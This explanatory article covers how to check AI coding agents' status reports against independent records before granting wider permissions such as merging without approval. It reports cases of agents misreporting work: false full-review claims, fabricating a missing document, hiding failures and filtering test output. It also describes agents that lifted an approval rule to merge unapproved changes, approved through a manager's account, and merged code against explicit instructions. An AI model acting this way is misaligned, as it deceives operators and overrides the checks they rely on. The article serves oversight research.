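# Verifying an AI agent's reports before giving it more permissions

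## The permission gate and the records it reads

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. Software around the model gives it a task, then runs the commands it chooses (such as opening a file, running tests or sending a message) and returns the results until the model stops. The agent then usually writes a short report of what it did. People who delegate work this way seldom follow each command, so the report is often all they read. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 work reports.

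An organisation would like to decide how much freedom to give an agent based on its past work, but much of what the organisation knows about that work comes from the agent. One answer is to break each report into statements that somebody can check, compare them with records the agent did not write, and count only the confirmed statements towards wider permissions.

### The merge-permission example

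An invented software company keeps its code on GitHub, a service that stores code and its history. Every change to the main copy of the code starts on a separate copy, called a branch. The programmer then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to bring the changes into the main copy. Accepting the proposal is called merging, and merged changes reach customers within minutes. The company's coding agent may open pull requests, but a person has to approve each one before it merges. The agent's operator, an engineering manager who answers for its work, is considering letting it merge pull requests without that approval.

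A *permission* is a right to take one class of action, with or without human approval. Pushing code to a branch, opening a pull request and merging it are three permissions, and real products already separate them. GitHub's Copilot agent can push only to branches whose names begin with "copilot/" (Microsoft, *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*). Its pull requests start as drafts and need approval from a person other than the developer who asked for the work (Microsoft, *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*). *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) covers 29,585 pull requests, most of them from mid-2025. For three of the five tools studied, agents started at least 96% of the pull requests, but software authorised the merge in fewer than one in a thousand.

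The case for going further is mostly that it would save time. A developer who opens a pull request may wait days for a colleague to read it, and *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes replacing the human approval with an automated sign-off based on test coverage, security scans and similar reports. Part of this is already possible on GitHub. Since September 2026, repository owners can let Copilot's reviewing agent submit approvals that count towards the required number, though the setting is off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

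The approval that the operator would give up may also be less thorough than the rule suggests. Chung and Hassan found that with some tools most pull requests reached the main branch with no recorded review. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, surveyed the two engineers who review agents' code at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is technical lead. One of them reported reading a good part of each change but not every line, and relying on review agents for the rest. A fair comparison would therefore measure what the present reviewers catch instead of assuming that they inspect every change carefully.

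### From task to permission decision

The *permission gate* is the rule for deciding, from verified evidence, whether to widen, keep or reduce an agent's permissions. It comes at the end of the sequence of task, actions, report, evidence, verdicts and decision. Each step leaves a record. Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that whether anyone can trust a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. They treat the agent and the team that runs it as one audited party, because either may leave things out of the records they keep. A writer is independent if the audited party cannot alter that writer's records.

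An engineer writes in the company's issue tracker that invoices show the wrong date for some customers. The agent's task is to correct the web page and the PDF export, run the full test suite and open a pull request. The tracker stores the text with the engineer's name and a timestamp. Anyone who can edit the issue, possibly including the agent, could change it later, and a shortened issue would make half-finished work look complete. A checker therefore needs the issue's wording from when the work began.

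The agent then searches the code, edits two files, runs the 41 tests that concern dates, pushes a branch and opens pull request 212. All of this passes through the *harness*, the software that runs the model as an agent and relays its tool calls to the outside world. The model only proposes actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes the harness as determining the conditions under which a proposal takes effect.

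The harness usually also writes the *action trace*, the ordered record of the agent's tool calls, their arguments and their results. Whoever runs the harness can edit that trace, and so can the agent if it can write to the file. *Hearsay* (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer of the run's record in every one. In the example, GitHub separately records the push and the pull request and runs the full test suite on its own machines, so the company has a better record for part of the work. A record of the same actions or effects is an *independent record* if neither the agent nor its operators can alter it.

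The agent then writes its *status report*, an account of what it did, what it checked and what state it left things in. Suppose it writes that it corrected the date on the web page and in the PDF export, that it ran the full test suite and everything passed, and that pull request 212 is open. Each of these is a *claim*, a statement that somebody can check separately. Only the agent writes the report, and if the report is in the pull request's description, the agent can rewrite it at any time.

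A checker (a person, or a program the agent does not control) looks for records that bear on each claim. GitHub's record shows that pull request 212 contains the agent's latest change. The action trace contains one test command, which covers only the date tests. No record shows that anyone opened a PDF. A colleague could fill that gap by building the invoice from the exact version in the pull request, checking the date and signing a note that it is correct. The note would be a *status attestation*: a statement by someone other than the agent, based on named evidence, that a reported status holds.

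An attestation is only as reliable as the account that makes it. At Bashi, AI agents worked through people's GitHub accounts, and from 3 October 2026 the company enforced a rule that someone other than the author must approve every change to the main branch. Manji, the technical lead, examined 263 merges from the following two weeks, excluding those by an automatic updating bot, and all of them satisfied the rule. But in 71 of them, the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account, and GitHub recorded it as an ordinary approval by Manji. Some of the approvals that agents submitted this way conveyed Manji's own decisions, while Manji had left others to the agents, and no record shows which were which. Manji concludes that a record of a decision is not independent evidence if the agent can write it.

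The checker now gives a verdict on each claim, which the records may confirm, contradict or leave undecidable. GitHub's record confirms that the pull request is open. If the trace is complete, it contradicts the claim about the full test suite. This verdict stands even if GitHub's own run of the suite passes an hour later, because the claim was about what the agent had done. Without the colleague's note, the claim about the PDF is undecidable. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) describes a design for monitoring coding agents that applies the same caution. A task that the agent declares finished stays "claimed done" until a check run after the last edit passes. Because the checker writes the verdicts, its independence matters too. Shi and DiFranzo warn of arrangements in which the system that acted also validates its own work. An operator who badly wants faster merging may not be impartial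 either.

Finally, the operator applies the gate to the verdicts from many tasks to decide whether to drop the approval step. A record with false claims about testing gives little reason to drop it. The operator carries out the decision through branch protection, a GitHub setting that determines what a change needs before it can merge. Anyone with administrator rights can alter this setting. On 25 September, before Bashi AI's rule had taken full effect, one agent session lifted the approval requirement for administrators. It and its helper agents then merged nine unapproved pull requests before restoring the requirement about two hours later. The credentials that let an agent approve a change also let it suspend the rule on approvals, so an operator has to deny the agent access to that setting before relying on the gate.

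### Overclaims and underclaims

An *overclaim* is a report that asserts more than the agent's own evidence supports, and an *underclaim* is one that asserts less. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of overclaiming, which counts a report only if the agent's own context contradicts it. This definition does not depend on the agent's intentions or on whether the task succeeded. An agent that openly reports unfinished work has not overclaimed.

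The table sets the agent's report about the date fix against the facts.

| The agent reports | The fix works | The fix does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Done | Correct, though still an overclaim if the agent never checked | Overclaim, unless the agent's evidence honestly pointed to success |
| Not done | Underclaim, in the loose sense that benchmarks often use | Correct report of failure |
| Unsure | Honest if the agent's evidence left the matter open; underclaim if the evidence had already settled it | Honest if the evidence left the matter open; too favourable if the agent had already seen the fix fail |

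Several cells can be read two ways because the facts alone do not show whether a report was honest. The checker also has to know what the agent had seen when it wrote the report, which is one reason to keep the action trace even when a better record of the outcome exists.

The numbers in these cells vary widely between agents. *CURA* (2026) includes counts for two agents that operate a computer through its ordinary interface, each on the same 361 tasks. The weaker agent declared failure 142 times. The stronger one solved far more tasks and never declared failure, but 64 of its 331 completion claims were false. An operator who relied on it to report its own failures would have missed all 64.

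The two errors also harm the operator in different ways. An overclaim gives the operator no reason to check the work. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong place, and the pull request that the user cared about had not changed. The user noticed only because the page still showed conflicts, and the agent then needed several more attempts to deliver the work it had reported as finished. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for a completion claim that does not match the real state of things, and warns that such errors spread silently.

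An underclaim makes someone check work that didn't need checking. If the agent had opened the PDF, seen the right date and still reported that it was unsure, a colleague would spend ten minutes confirming what the agent already knew. The loss is small and visible, but it recurs with every task, and after enough tasks people are redoing the agent's work. Underclaiming can also throw away good results. Another agent in the study by Yang and colleagues reported adding an explanatory label in seven places on a website, but had missed one. If it withdrew the whole claim instead of correcting that one item, the record would lose the six labels it did add. Yang and colleagues point out that a score which rewards only the absence of false claims favours leaving things out. A permission gate that used such a score would promote an agent that never commits itself to anything, even though such an agent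 gives the operator nothing to confirm.

### Why wider permissions raise the stakes

While the approval step exists, at least one more person has a chance to catch a false claim about the tests by opening the pull request and seeing that something is missing. If the agent merges alone, the code can reach customers before anyone reads the claim. In the sessions Khan and Kumar K S studied, a person received the work at the end of every exchange. They call that person the last line of defence, and for this reason they place merging and deploying without human approval at the top of their scale of autonomy.

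Agents also work fast, which can leave people little time to step in. On 14 October, one of the agents at Bashi AI merged seven pull requests in 58 seconds. For six of them, the required tests on the newly combined code didn't start until 8 to 11 minutes after the merge. The tests all passed, and the merges went into working branches that the approval rule did not cover, so Manji counts no violation.

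When fewer people are watching, an operator also depends more on the agent's report to learn that anything happened. In August, an agent at the same company was told to do research, report back and take no action, but it merged two pull requests. The team found out from a routine query, not from the agent's report. A checker might have confirmed every claim in that report and still missed the merges.

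The report also matters to everyone who works from it afterwards. An agent that resumes a task in a new session has no memory of the previous session and relies on its written record. Yang and colleagues observe that a false claim which passes review may never be checked again, because whoever continues the work reads the report without retracing the actions behind it. One agent in their study told its user that a fix was "already on that PR", but the pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. A later session that trusted this claim would build on code without the fix. That session can come days later. In 45 sessions from a single developer, Khan and Kumar K S found a median of 8.8 days between one session's last change to a file and another session's reading of it.

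The permission gate uses the same reports. If the checker misses a false claim, that claim counts as a confirmed result and brings the agent closer to merging alone. Once the agent merges alone, fewer people can notice the next false claim.

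## How often agents misreport their own work

Published rates of false reporting by AI agents run from 3% to more than 90%. Much of the spread comes from which cases researchers include. Some measure the rate across all reports, some measure it only across tasks that the agent failed or left unfinished, and some first put an obstacle in the agent's way. An agent that misreports 80% of its unfinished tasks may still misreport few tasks overall if it finishes most of them.

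### Unread files in OverclaimBench

OverclaimBench, which Smyth and colleagues released in September 2026, tests whether agents accurately report which files they read, a claim that is easy to check. In each of its five tasks, the agent receives a folder and must write a one-page brief. The agent audits the security of a billing service (100 files), reviews a company's infrastructure configuration (100), decides whether a payments service is ready for release (221), vets a collection of mathematical proofs (240) or plans a software team's next round of work from its backlog (519). The researchers planted one to four defects in each folder, such as a fraud alarm that triggers no response.

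Nothing in the folders is missing or broken, and any of the proprietary models can take in all of a task's files at once. An agent can read everything, or read part of it and say so. The prompt also asks the agent to describe the scope of its review, so an agent that doesn't mention what it didn't read has failed to answer a question.

The tests covered eight proprietary models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok families, each run in its maker's command-line tool, and four models with freely available weights, all run in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

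To measure coverage, Smyth and colleagues listed the lines in each file that appear in no other file. A file counted as touched if at least one of those lines appeared in a tool call's result; a filename or command alone was not enough. Lines also counted if they were read by a subagent, a helper agent to which the main agent hands part of the work. The measure is generous, because an agent that saw one such line of a long file got credit for the whole file. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each incomplete run's final message and brief with the list of untouched files. It classified whether the agent had claimed a full review, left the gap unmentioned or admitted it. It repeated this eight times for every incomplete run and gave the same verdict each time for 91.1% of them.

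Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. Of those incomplete runs, 80.4% had a misleading report, with 52.8% claiming a full review and another 27.5% omitting the untouched files. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 claimed a full review in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, but it omitted the untouched files in 65.9%.

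In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof out of 240 and reported reading all of them in full. Across the benchmark, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so users could infer almost nothing from the claim about how much an agent had read. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar case from ordinary use, described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user gave Claude Code 80 files to check and fix, and the agent reported all 80 done after opening 11. This anecdote is secondhand, but it closely matches the pattern in the benchmark.

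Other reports were misleading even though they contained no false sentences. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. That was true, but it had never opened 85 of the modules. A checker who tested only that sentence would have confirmed it.

The planted defects show what the unread files cost the user.

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
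|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Left files untouched and claimed a full review | 409 | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Left files untouched and did not mention it | 213 | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Left files untouched and admitted it | 152 | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, partly because agents admitted gaps more often in the proof review, where errors are also harder to find. Even so, an honest report is not a sign of good work. It protects the user by making clear that the review is unfinished. One Claude Opus 5 run listed the 74 proofs it had read line by line and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you." A permission gate could credit that agent for its reporting, but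 not for a finished review.

Touching every file didn't guarantee a good review either. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had received all the relevant lines, and 1.8% otherwise. In a separate test, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a faulty proof on its own. Some runs restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form and then certified the proof, an error that a log of opened files would not reveal. Those runs also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. The researchers suspect that the model recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one on the page.

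Splitting the reading among subagents improved coverage. In a further experiment with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues required subagents in 600 runs and forbade them in another 600. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, and the share of planted defects that agents reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. However, the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The number of misleading reports still fell, from 276 to 183, because far fewer reviews were incomplete. Requiring subagents therefore makes sense for improving reviews, but it gives an operator less reason to expect the agent to disclose any remaining gap.

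Smyth and colleagues made the folders large and spread the evidence across them because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, so their results don't show that agents skip files in two thirds of ordinary jobs. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. The finding that does carry over is that all twelve models misled users in most of their incomplete runs, even though nobody pressed them to and they could have answered truthfully.

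### False claims in real coding sessions

Logs of real work avoid the problem of artificial tasks, but someone still has to find the false claims in them. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which an agent's behaviour departed from what the developer wanted. Smyth and colleagues report that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of those episodes (not of all sessions). Yang and colleagues point out that the episodes were identified through developers' corrections and complaints, so the figure leaves out false claims that nobody noticed. The share grew over time, though this may be partly because developers became better at spotting such claims.

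For a closer study, Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 of those annotations and kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim about the agent's work and the agent then conceded or corrected it. They could establish what had gone wrong for 339 claims, which they sorted into four categories and eleven subtypes. A claim can fall under more than one.

| Category | Subtype | Claims | What goes wrong |
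|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations (45) | Quantities | 11 | A number conflicts with the record or goes beyond it |
| | Action history | 13 | The agent misstates whether or when it acted, or what the action changed |
| | Check outcomes | 21 | The check's output contradicts the reported verdict or does not establish it |
| Misattributed evidence (28) | Source | 3 | The information came from somewhere other than the stated source |
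| | Object | 13 | The agent credits work on one component to another |
| | Artifact state | 12 | The agent credits work or results from one version to another |
| Overstated task success (235) | Completeness | 110 | A required part is missing from supposedly complete work |
| | Condition handling | 71 | The promised behaviour fails under a condition that the promise covers |
| | Intermediate results as proof | 56 | The agent treats an edit or a narrow check as proof of a wider effect |
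| Faulty technical explanations (42) | Causes | 25 | The agent presents an unproven cause as established |
| | Rules | 17 | The agent gives a wrong rule about how a tool or program behaves |

In one case an agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and formatting, and filtered the output so that only a summary line remained: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean," but the line shows only that the check ran. A later check found a formatting error, and Biome can print the same summary alongside warnings.

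Another agent rebuilt a plugin that had been hanging when the program started. It tested the plugin with a stand-in for the real program, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung when the user tried it right away.

A third agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy." The service was healthy, but the result showed an older version of the code because the old process was still running and the new build had not started.

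All three agents had done real work and relied on genuine evidence, but they drew broader conclusions than that evidence supported. A passing test shows that one version of the code works under the conditions tested, whereas a report usually makes a claim about the whole task. This is why Yang and colleagues so often found genuine edits and passing tests alongside false claims, and why overstated success accounts for 69.3% of the claims they classified. A passing test can make the problem worse by giving readers a good reason to believe the rest of the report.

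Yang and colleagues selected the 339 claims for being false or unsupported, so those claims can't be used to estimate how common such errors are. To estimate that, they drew a separate random sample of reports, with at most one per session, and compared each report with the records that preceded it. They did not count a claim as false merely because the agent had run no test. Their figure of 37% comes from this sample, in which 162 of 435 reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Of those 162 reports, 62 contained one such claim and 57 contained three or more.

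This is the closest available figure to an everyday rate, but it comes from an unusual group. The sessions come from SWE-chat, a collection of logs from developers who chose to record their agents' work on public projects. The collection has no private company code and is missing many abandoned sessions. Yang and colleagues also kept reports in the total when they couldn't settle every claim, so the true share in their sample may be higher. They say the figure describes these reports and is not an estimate for coding agents in general.

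Users sent a median of three further messages, and an average of 4.3, to sort out a false claim. The agent's responses and commands took a median of 5.6 minutes and an average of 12.7, and they took more than 32 minutes in a tenth of cases. These times include waiting for the machine but not the gaps before a user's next message, so they don't measure human labour. They also don't cover claims that nobody challenged.

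One agent created four to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14. When the user asked about the figure, the agent recounted and found 10. It then also had to correct the project's status file and get that correction into the main copy of the code.

Yang and colleagues also classed 40.28% of users' messages in these cases as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. The share was still 30.71% when they left out each user's first challenge. Broken software can irritate people even when the agent describes it accurately, so the false report may not account for the whole difference.

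### Obstacles, failed tasks and inherited summaries

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, studied what agents report when a task goes wrong. They gave eleven models 200 simple tasks, each with one of five obstacles: the tool for reading files was broken, the attached file lacked the necessary information, the right file was unreadable but a similar one was next to it, the agent had no download tool, or the document it had to download did not exist. The honest response was to report the obstacle.

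On average, agents failed to report the broken reading tool in 62.5% of runs and the missing download tool in 72.1%. They used the similar file without disclosing the substitution in 53.6%. When the document did not exist, they wrote and saved a fake one in 45.0% of runs, then usually analysed it as if it were real. Guo and colleagues call this deception because the trace often shows that the agent recognised the failure before it made something up. These rates apply only when something has blocked the task, and Guo and colleagues do not indicate how often that happens in normal use. Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier.

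*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* also reports false claims as a share of failures. It covers 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with models from eight families. A program identified failures by comparing the final state of the company's records with what the task required. Agents failed 1,730 times, and in 616 of those failures the closing message claimed a completed action that had not happened. That is 36% of the failures and about 6% of all conversations. The study classified the closing messages by typical phrases, and human readers agreed with the classification in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

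The rate depended heavily on the setting. False claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. The telecom result is encouraging for verification, but it comes from one type of task, which may differ from the others in other ways. The paper calls for more settings with independent checks before attributing the low rate to the check. In a second set of tasks, where coding agents operated personal apps, the rate was 75.8% among failed runs in which the agent declared an outcome. The models tested there include GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents.

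*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower rate of misreporting among coding agents asked to build and improve other agents. The coding agents' own records contradicted 6 of 42 final reports on new agents and 3 of 19 on attempts to improve existing ones. All nine claimed completion, while some of the other reports admitted partial failure.

The work was still poor. Eleven of the newly built agents finished development with at least 90 points out of 100 on the practice cases, but they averaged 9.9 on cases their builders had not seen. A builder could therefore have reported its practice score truthfully and still delivered an agent that hardly worked. Of the 33 modified agents that the builders delivered, 13 also made false reports at run time, describing outcomes that their own logs or stored data contradicted. These numbers are small, the tasks were unusually hard, and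 AI tools helped label the failures before the researchers reviewed the results.

A false claim can also carry over into later sessions. When a long session fills the space available to the model, tools such as Claude Code replace the earlier conversation with a summary. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which a script was sending a series of queries to an outside service. The first two results appeared on the screen, but a time limit stopped the script before it could save them. The summary recorded both queries as completed, with their results. A new session, running a different version of the model, accepted the results as established, and so did a separate chat session. When the user opened the output file, it contained only eleven failed attempts. These presumably came from another run, since the script had stopped before saving, but the paper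 does not explain this.

One user's experience with one tool doesn't show how often this happens. The user reported three similar failures from the same two days, but they may reflect that person's way of working. The case matters because a checker who compared the second session's report only with its context would have missed the error. The session reported what its context contained, so it did not overclaim by the definition that Smyth and colleagues use. Somebody found the error by opening the file.

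### Why agents misreport

Most of these researchers suspect that training rewards work that looks finished. After a model has learned from text, developers train it further on tasks. A grader scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader mostly sees the final report, unfinished work with a convincing report can score as well as finished work, and a report that admits a gap may score lower. Often a single score covers the whole attempt, so a false sentence in an attempt that looks successful gets reinforced along with everything else.

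There is some direct evidence that training rewards can teach models to claim success falsely. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what tools would return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from the judge without making the predictions more accurate. These examples show that the mechanism exists, but not that it caused agents to leave files unread in OverclaimBench, and Smyth and colleagues say they did not test whether it did. Tang and colleagues also suggested that current rewards favour completion over honest reporting, an idea that Yang and colleagues list as untested.

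The same behaviour could arise even if the graders never made a mistake. If every training task were easy enough for the model to do all the work it reported, a model that had learned to finish tasks would score the same as one that had learned to report them finished. The difference would appear only later, on tasks long enough for a false report to take much less effort than the work. This would explain why simpler collections of files did not reliably produce false reports in OverclaimBench. It fits less well with *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, where agents made more false claims of success on easier tasks, often after doing very little. The two results may not conflict, because an agent that fails an easy task may see fewer signs that anything is wrong.

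Pressure to save computing power is another possible cause. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Nolan that developers train models to solve problems without using too much of it. Aditya Singhal, who works on agents at Amazon, said human graders preferred longer answers, which cost more to produce, so developers pushed models to be concise. Models pushed too far do less than users asked without saying so. This could explain why an agent skips files, but not why it then claims to have read them, since admitting the gap would take only a sentence.

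There is experimental evidence that an agent's instructions and tools also affect how often it conceals failures. When Guo and colleagues explicitly told three models to be honest about failures, the rate of concealed failures fell from 63.8% to 25.0% for one, from 77.5% to 30.0% for another and from 83.3% to 50.0% for the third. In a separate test, they gave agents a tool for reporting failure. The share of runs in which agents didn't mention the broken reading tool fell from 92.5% to 25.0%, but for the missing download tool it only fell from 97.5% to 87.5%. Requiring a fixed output format made agents more likely to conceal a failure. Nobody retrained the models between these conditions, so the setup, which an operator can change, has a large influence on how often agents conceal failures.

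According to Nolan, OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its coding agent Codex sometimes falsely claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, including a request to change code that did not exist. Smyth and colleagues, citing the document OpenAI published with GPT-5, report that the company tried to correct this in training by giving models tasks they could not complete and rewarding them for admitting failure.

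In tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 always reported the problem when the document did not exist, while the other ten models failed to report it in 42.5% to 82.5% of runs. Yet GPT-5 failed to report the missing download tool in 72.5% of runs and the broken reading tool in 62.5%. The training may have worked for requests similar to the impossible ones it included but carried over poorly to other obstacles, though Guo and colleagues did not test that explanation.

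OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models did not do well on OverclaimBench. The three versions that Smyth and colleagues tested claimed a full review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and were misleading in 93.6%. The figures for the three Claude models were 65.1% and 73.0%. The GPT-5.6 models made the explicit false claim less often than the Claude models, but they admitted the gap less often too. Rewarding admissions of failure may have reduced outright false claims while doing little about silence. The OverclaimBench tasks were also quite different from the impossible ones, because the agent could have finished them and had to admit to skipping work rather than to failing.

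Without a version of GPT-5.6 that skipped this training, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the training helped. Smyth and colleagues doubt that any narrow correction will be enough, because they think all of a model's later training pushes it to appear finished. Their data don't establish that, but do show that models released after the correction still failed to disclose nearly all of their incomplete reviews.

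## Writing a status report as checkable claims

In OverclaimBench, one agent misled its user with a true sentence that left out the modules it had never opened. It could do this because the report was free text, which let it choose what to mention and how precisely. A report made of separate claims with fixed fields leaves less room for vagueness. An agent can still be dishonest, but the same omission has to appear as an empty field or a false entry, and a checker can look for both.

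### What makes a claim auditable

Zhao and colleagues call a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy that the agent had to meet, and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle the claim, which the checker must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict

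All four must be set before anyone reads a record. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails because it names none of them. The definition adapts a step from professional auditing, in which auditors check, before accepting certain engagements, whether they have suitable criteria to judge against and can get the evidence. Zhao and colleagues leave out other parts of an audit, such as sampling and the auditor's independence.

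Setting the rule before reading the records matters because people can interpret records generously. An operator who wants code merged faster and sees 41 passing date tests could decide that those were the only tests that mattered. A rule that already required running the full test suite on the final version of the code would prevent this.

The rule leads to one of three verdicts, which Zhao and colleagues define for a claim that every action of a given kind met a policy.

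| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Contradicted | The records establish that at least one action covered by the claim broke the policy. If the violation is that something was missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for that period. |
| Supported | Evidence shows that the records captured every action covered by the claim, and each of those actions met the policy. |
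| Undecidable | Neither of the other verdicts applies. The checker names the missing record. |

A single bad action contradicts a claim about everything an agent did, but good actions support the claim only if the checker knows that no actions are missing from the record. Zhao and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that the agent's own log can never show that it is complete.

### Five states of evidence for one claim

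Zhao and colleagues apply the definition to an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. They made up the records as a teaching example and did not run an agent.

The firm states that a person approves every external email. Nobody can check this claim because it specifies no policy, period or record. The auditable version is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under that policy, each such email needs a grant, a recorded permission that specifies the recipient and the exact attachment. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. The new claim is narrower because it leaves out emails without attachments, and it also allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient at once.

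Three records are relevant to the claim. The agent writes its own log, an authorization server records every grant, and a mail gateway records every email that leaves the firm. The gateway also computes a fingerprint of each attachment, a short code that changes if the file changes.

Suppose the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It shows that the agent can email any address and that an approval step exists, but not what the agent sent, so the auditor can't tell whether the claim about March is true.

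With all three logs, the auditor can check individual emails. For one email, the agent's log lists a grant. The authorization server's log records that a user approved this grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and file, and the gateway's log records delivery at 10:02:15. This email met the policy, but to verify the March claim, the auditor has to match all the other deliveries in the same way.

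Another email went to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log shows a confirmation given in its chat window under the user's account, but the authorization server has no grant for the email. If the server's log is complete, this email broke the policy and contradicts the claim covering all of March. The confirmation doesn't change the verdict because the policy requires a grant, and only the agent's interface recorded the confirmation. The verdict doesn't settle whether the user wanted the agent to send the email, and they may well have.

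A third email also has no grant in any surviving record, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The verdict on this email is "undecidable" because a person may have approved it. Treating the gap as a violation would blame the agent for a lost file. The auditor reports the loss separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

In the last state, the agent's log has a valid signature and lists three emails, while the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The signature authenticates the entries in the log, but it can't reveal an email that was never logged. The agent may have sent the fourth email by another route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. The verdict on that email stays undecidable until another record shows who sent it. The firm could prevent this problem by having the gateway record which program sends each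 email.

Zhao and colleagues have not tested the method. They suggest testing it by planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some of the records and counting how often checkers still reach the right verdict.

### The fields of a claim

A claim about a month of emails justifies a long worksheet, but a coding agent makes several claims in every task, so it needs a shorter form. The form needs six fields besides the claim itself.

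The *object and revision* are the program, file or service the claim covers and its version. For code, the version is a commit, a saved state with its own identifier. If the agent that called an outdated live service healthy had named the new commit, anyone could have compared it with the running version.

The *conditions tested* include the inputs, the environment and any stand-ins for real components. For the plugin that passed its test and then hung in the real program, "starts normally in the stand-in" would have been a true claim, and the user would have known from it what to try next.

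The *evidence pointer* points to a specific place in a record, such as the output of one command. If it points to the whole log, the checker has to search for the evidence. It should point to the command's full output, because an agent can filter the output down to one reassuring line.

The *time of the evidence* is when the check ran, which may be long before the agent wrote its report. A test that ran before the last edit is weak evidence about the final code. *The verification.\* Constraint Family* (Krausz, 2026), an unfinished proposal for a technical specification, gives a checked claim separate expiry dates for the checker's signature, the calibration of its confidence scores and the evidence. Under the proposal, expired evidence may still help people review a past action, but it must not be used to authorise a new one. A permission gate could use the same distinction.

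The *what remains unchecked* field requires the agent to state the information that agents most often leave out. If the agent enters "nothing", it makes another claim, which a checker can disprove by finding one file the agent didn't open. In free text, leaving out this information would mislead the reader without making a claim that a checker could disprove.

The last field is the agent's *confidence* that the claim is true. Confidence is not evidence and should not affect the verdict, but a checker can use it to decide where to look first. Over many tasks, the operator can also compare it with the results of the checks. Krausz's proposal similarly does not let an action go ahead on a claim that nobody has tried to disprove, even if the evidence supports the claim with high confidence.

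In the merge example, suppose the agent had reported only "all tests pass, done". The table shows that report beside three claims based on the same work. The commit, times and percentages are invented.

| Field | Original report | Date tests | PDF export | Pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | "All tests pass, done" | All 41 date tests pass | The export code now uses the corrected date | Pull request 212 is open and contains the fix |
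| Object and revision | Not given | Invoice code, commit 4e7b | PDF export code, commit 4e7b | Pull request 212, commit 4e7b |
| Conditions tested | Not given | Sample invoices in two time zones | None | None needed |
| Evidence pointer | Not given | Output of the test command in the action trace | The edited file in the commit | GitHub's record of the pull request |
| Time of evidence | Not given | 14:02, four minutes after the last edit | 13:58 | 14:05 |
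| What remains unchecked | Nothing, by implication | The rest of the test suite | Whether a finished PDF shows the right date | Whether GitHub's own tests pass |
| Confidence | Complete, by implication | 99% | 85% | 99% |

The action trace contradicts the word "all" in the original report, and the checker can't judge "done" unless the operator has defined it. The three separate claims are narrower, and the checker can test each one. The engineering manager can also see from them that the next steps are to build a PDF and wait for GitHub's tests. When claims are separate, a mistake in one, such as the missing label in the earlier website example, doesn't invalidate the others.

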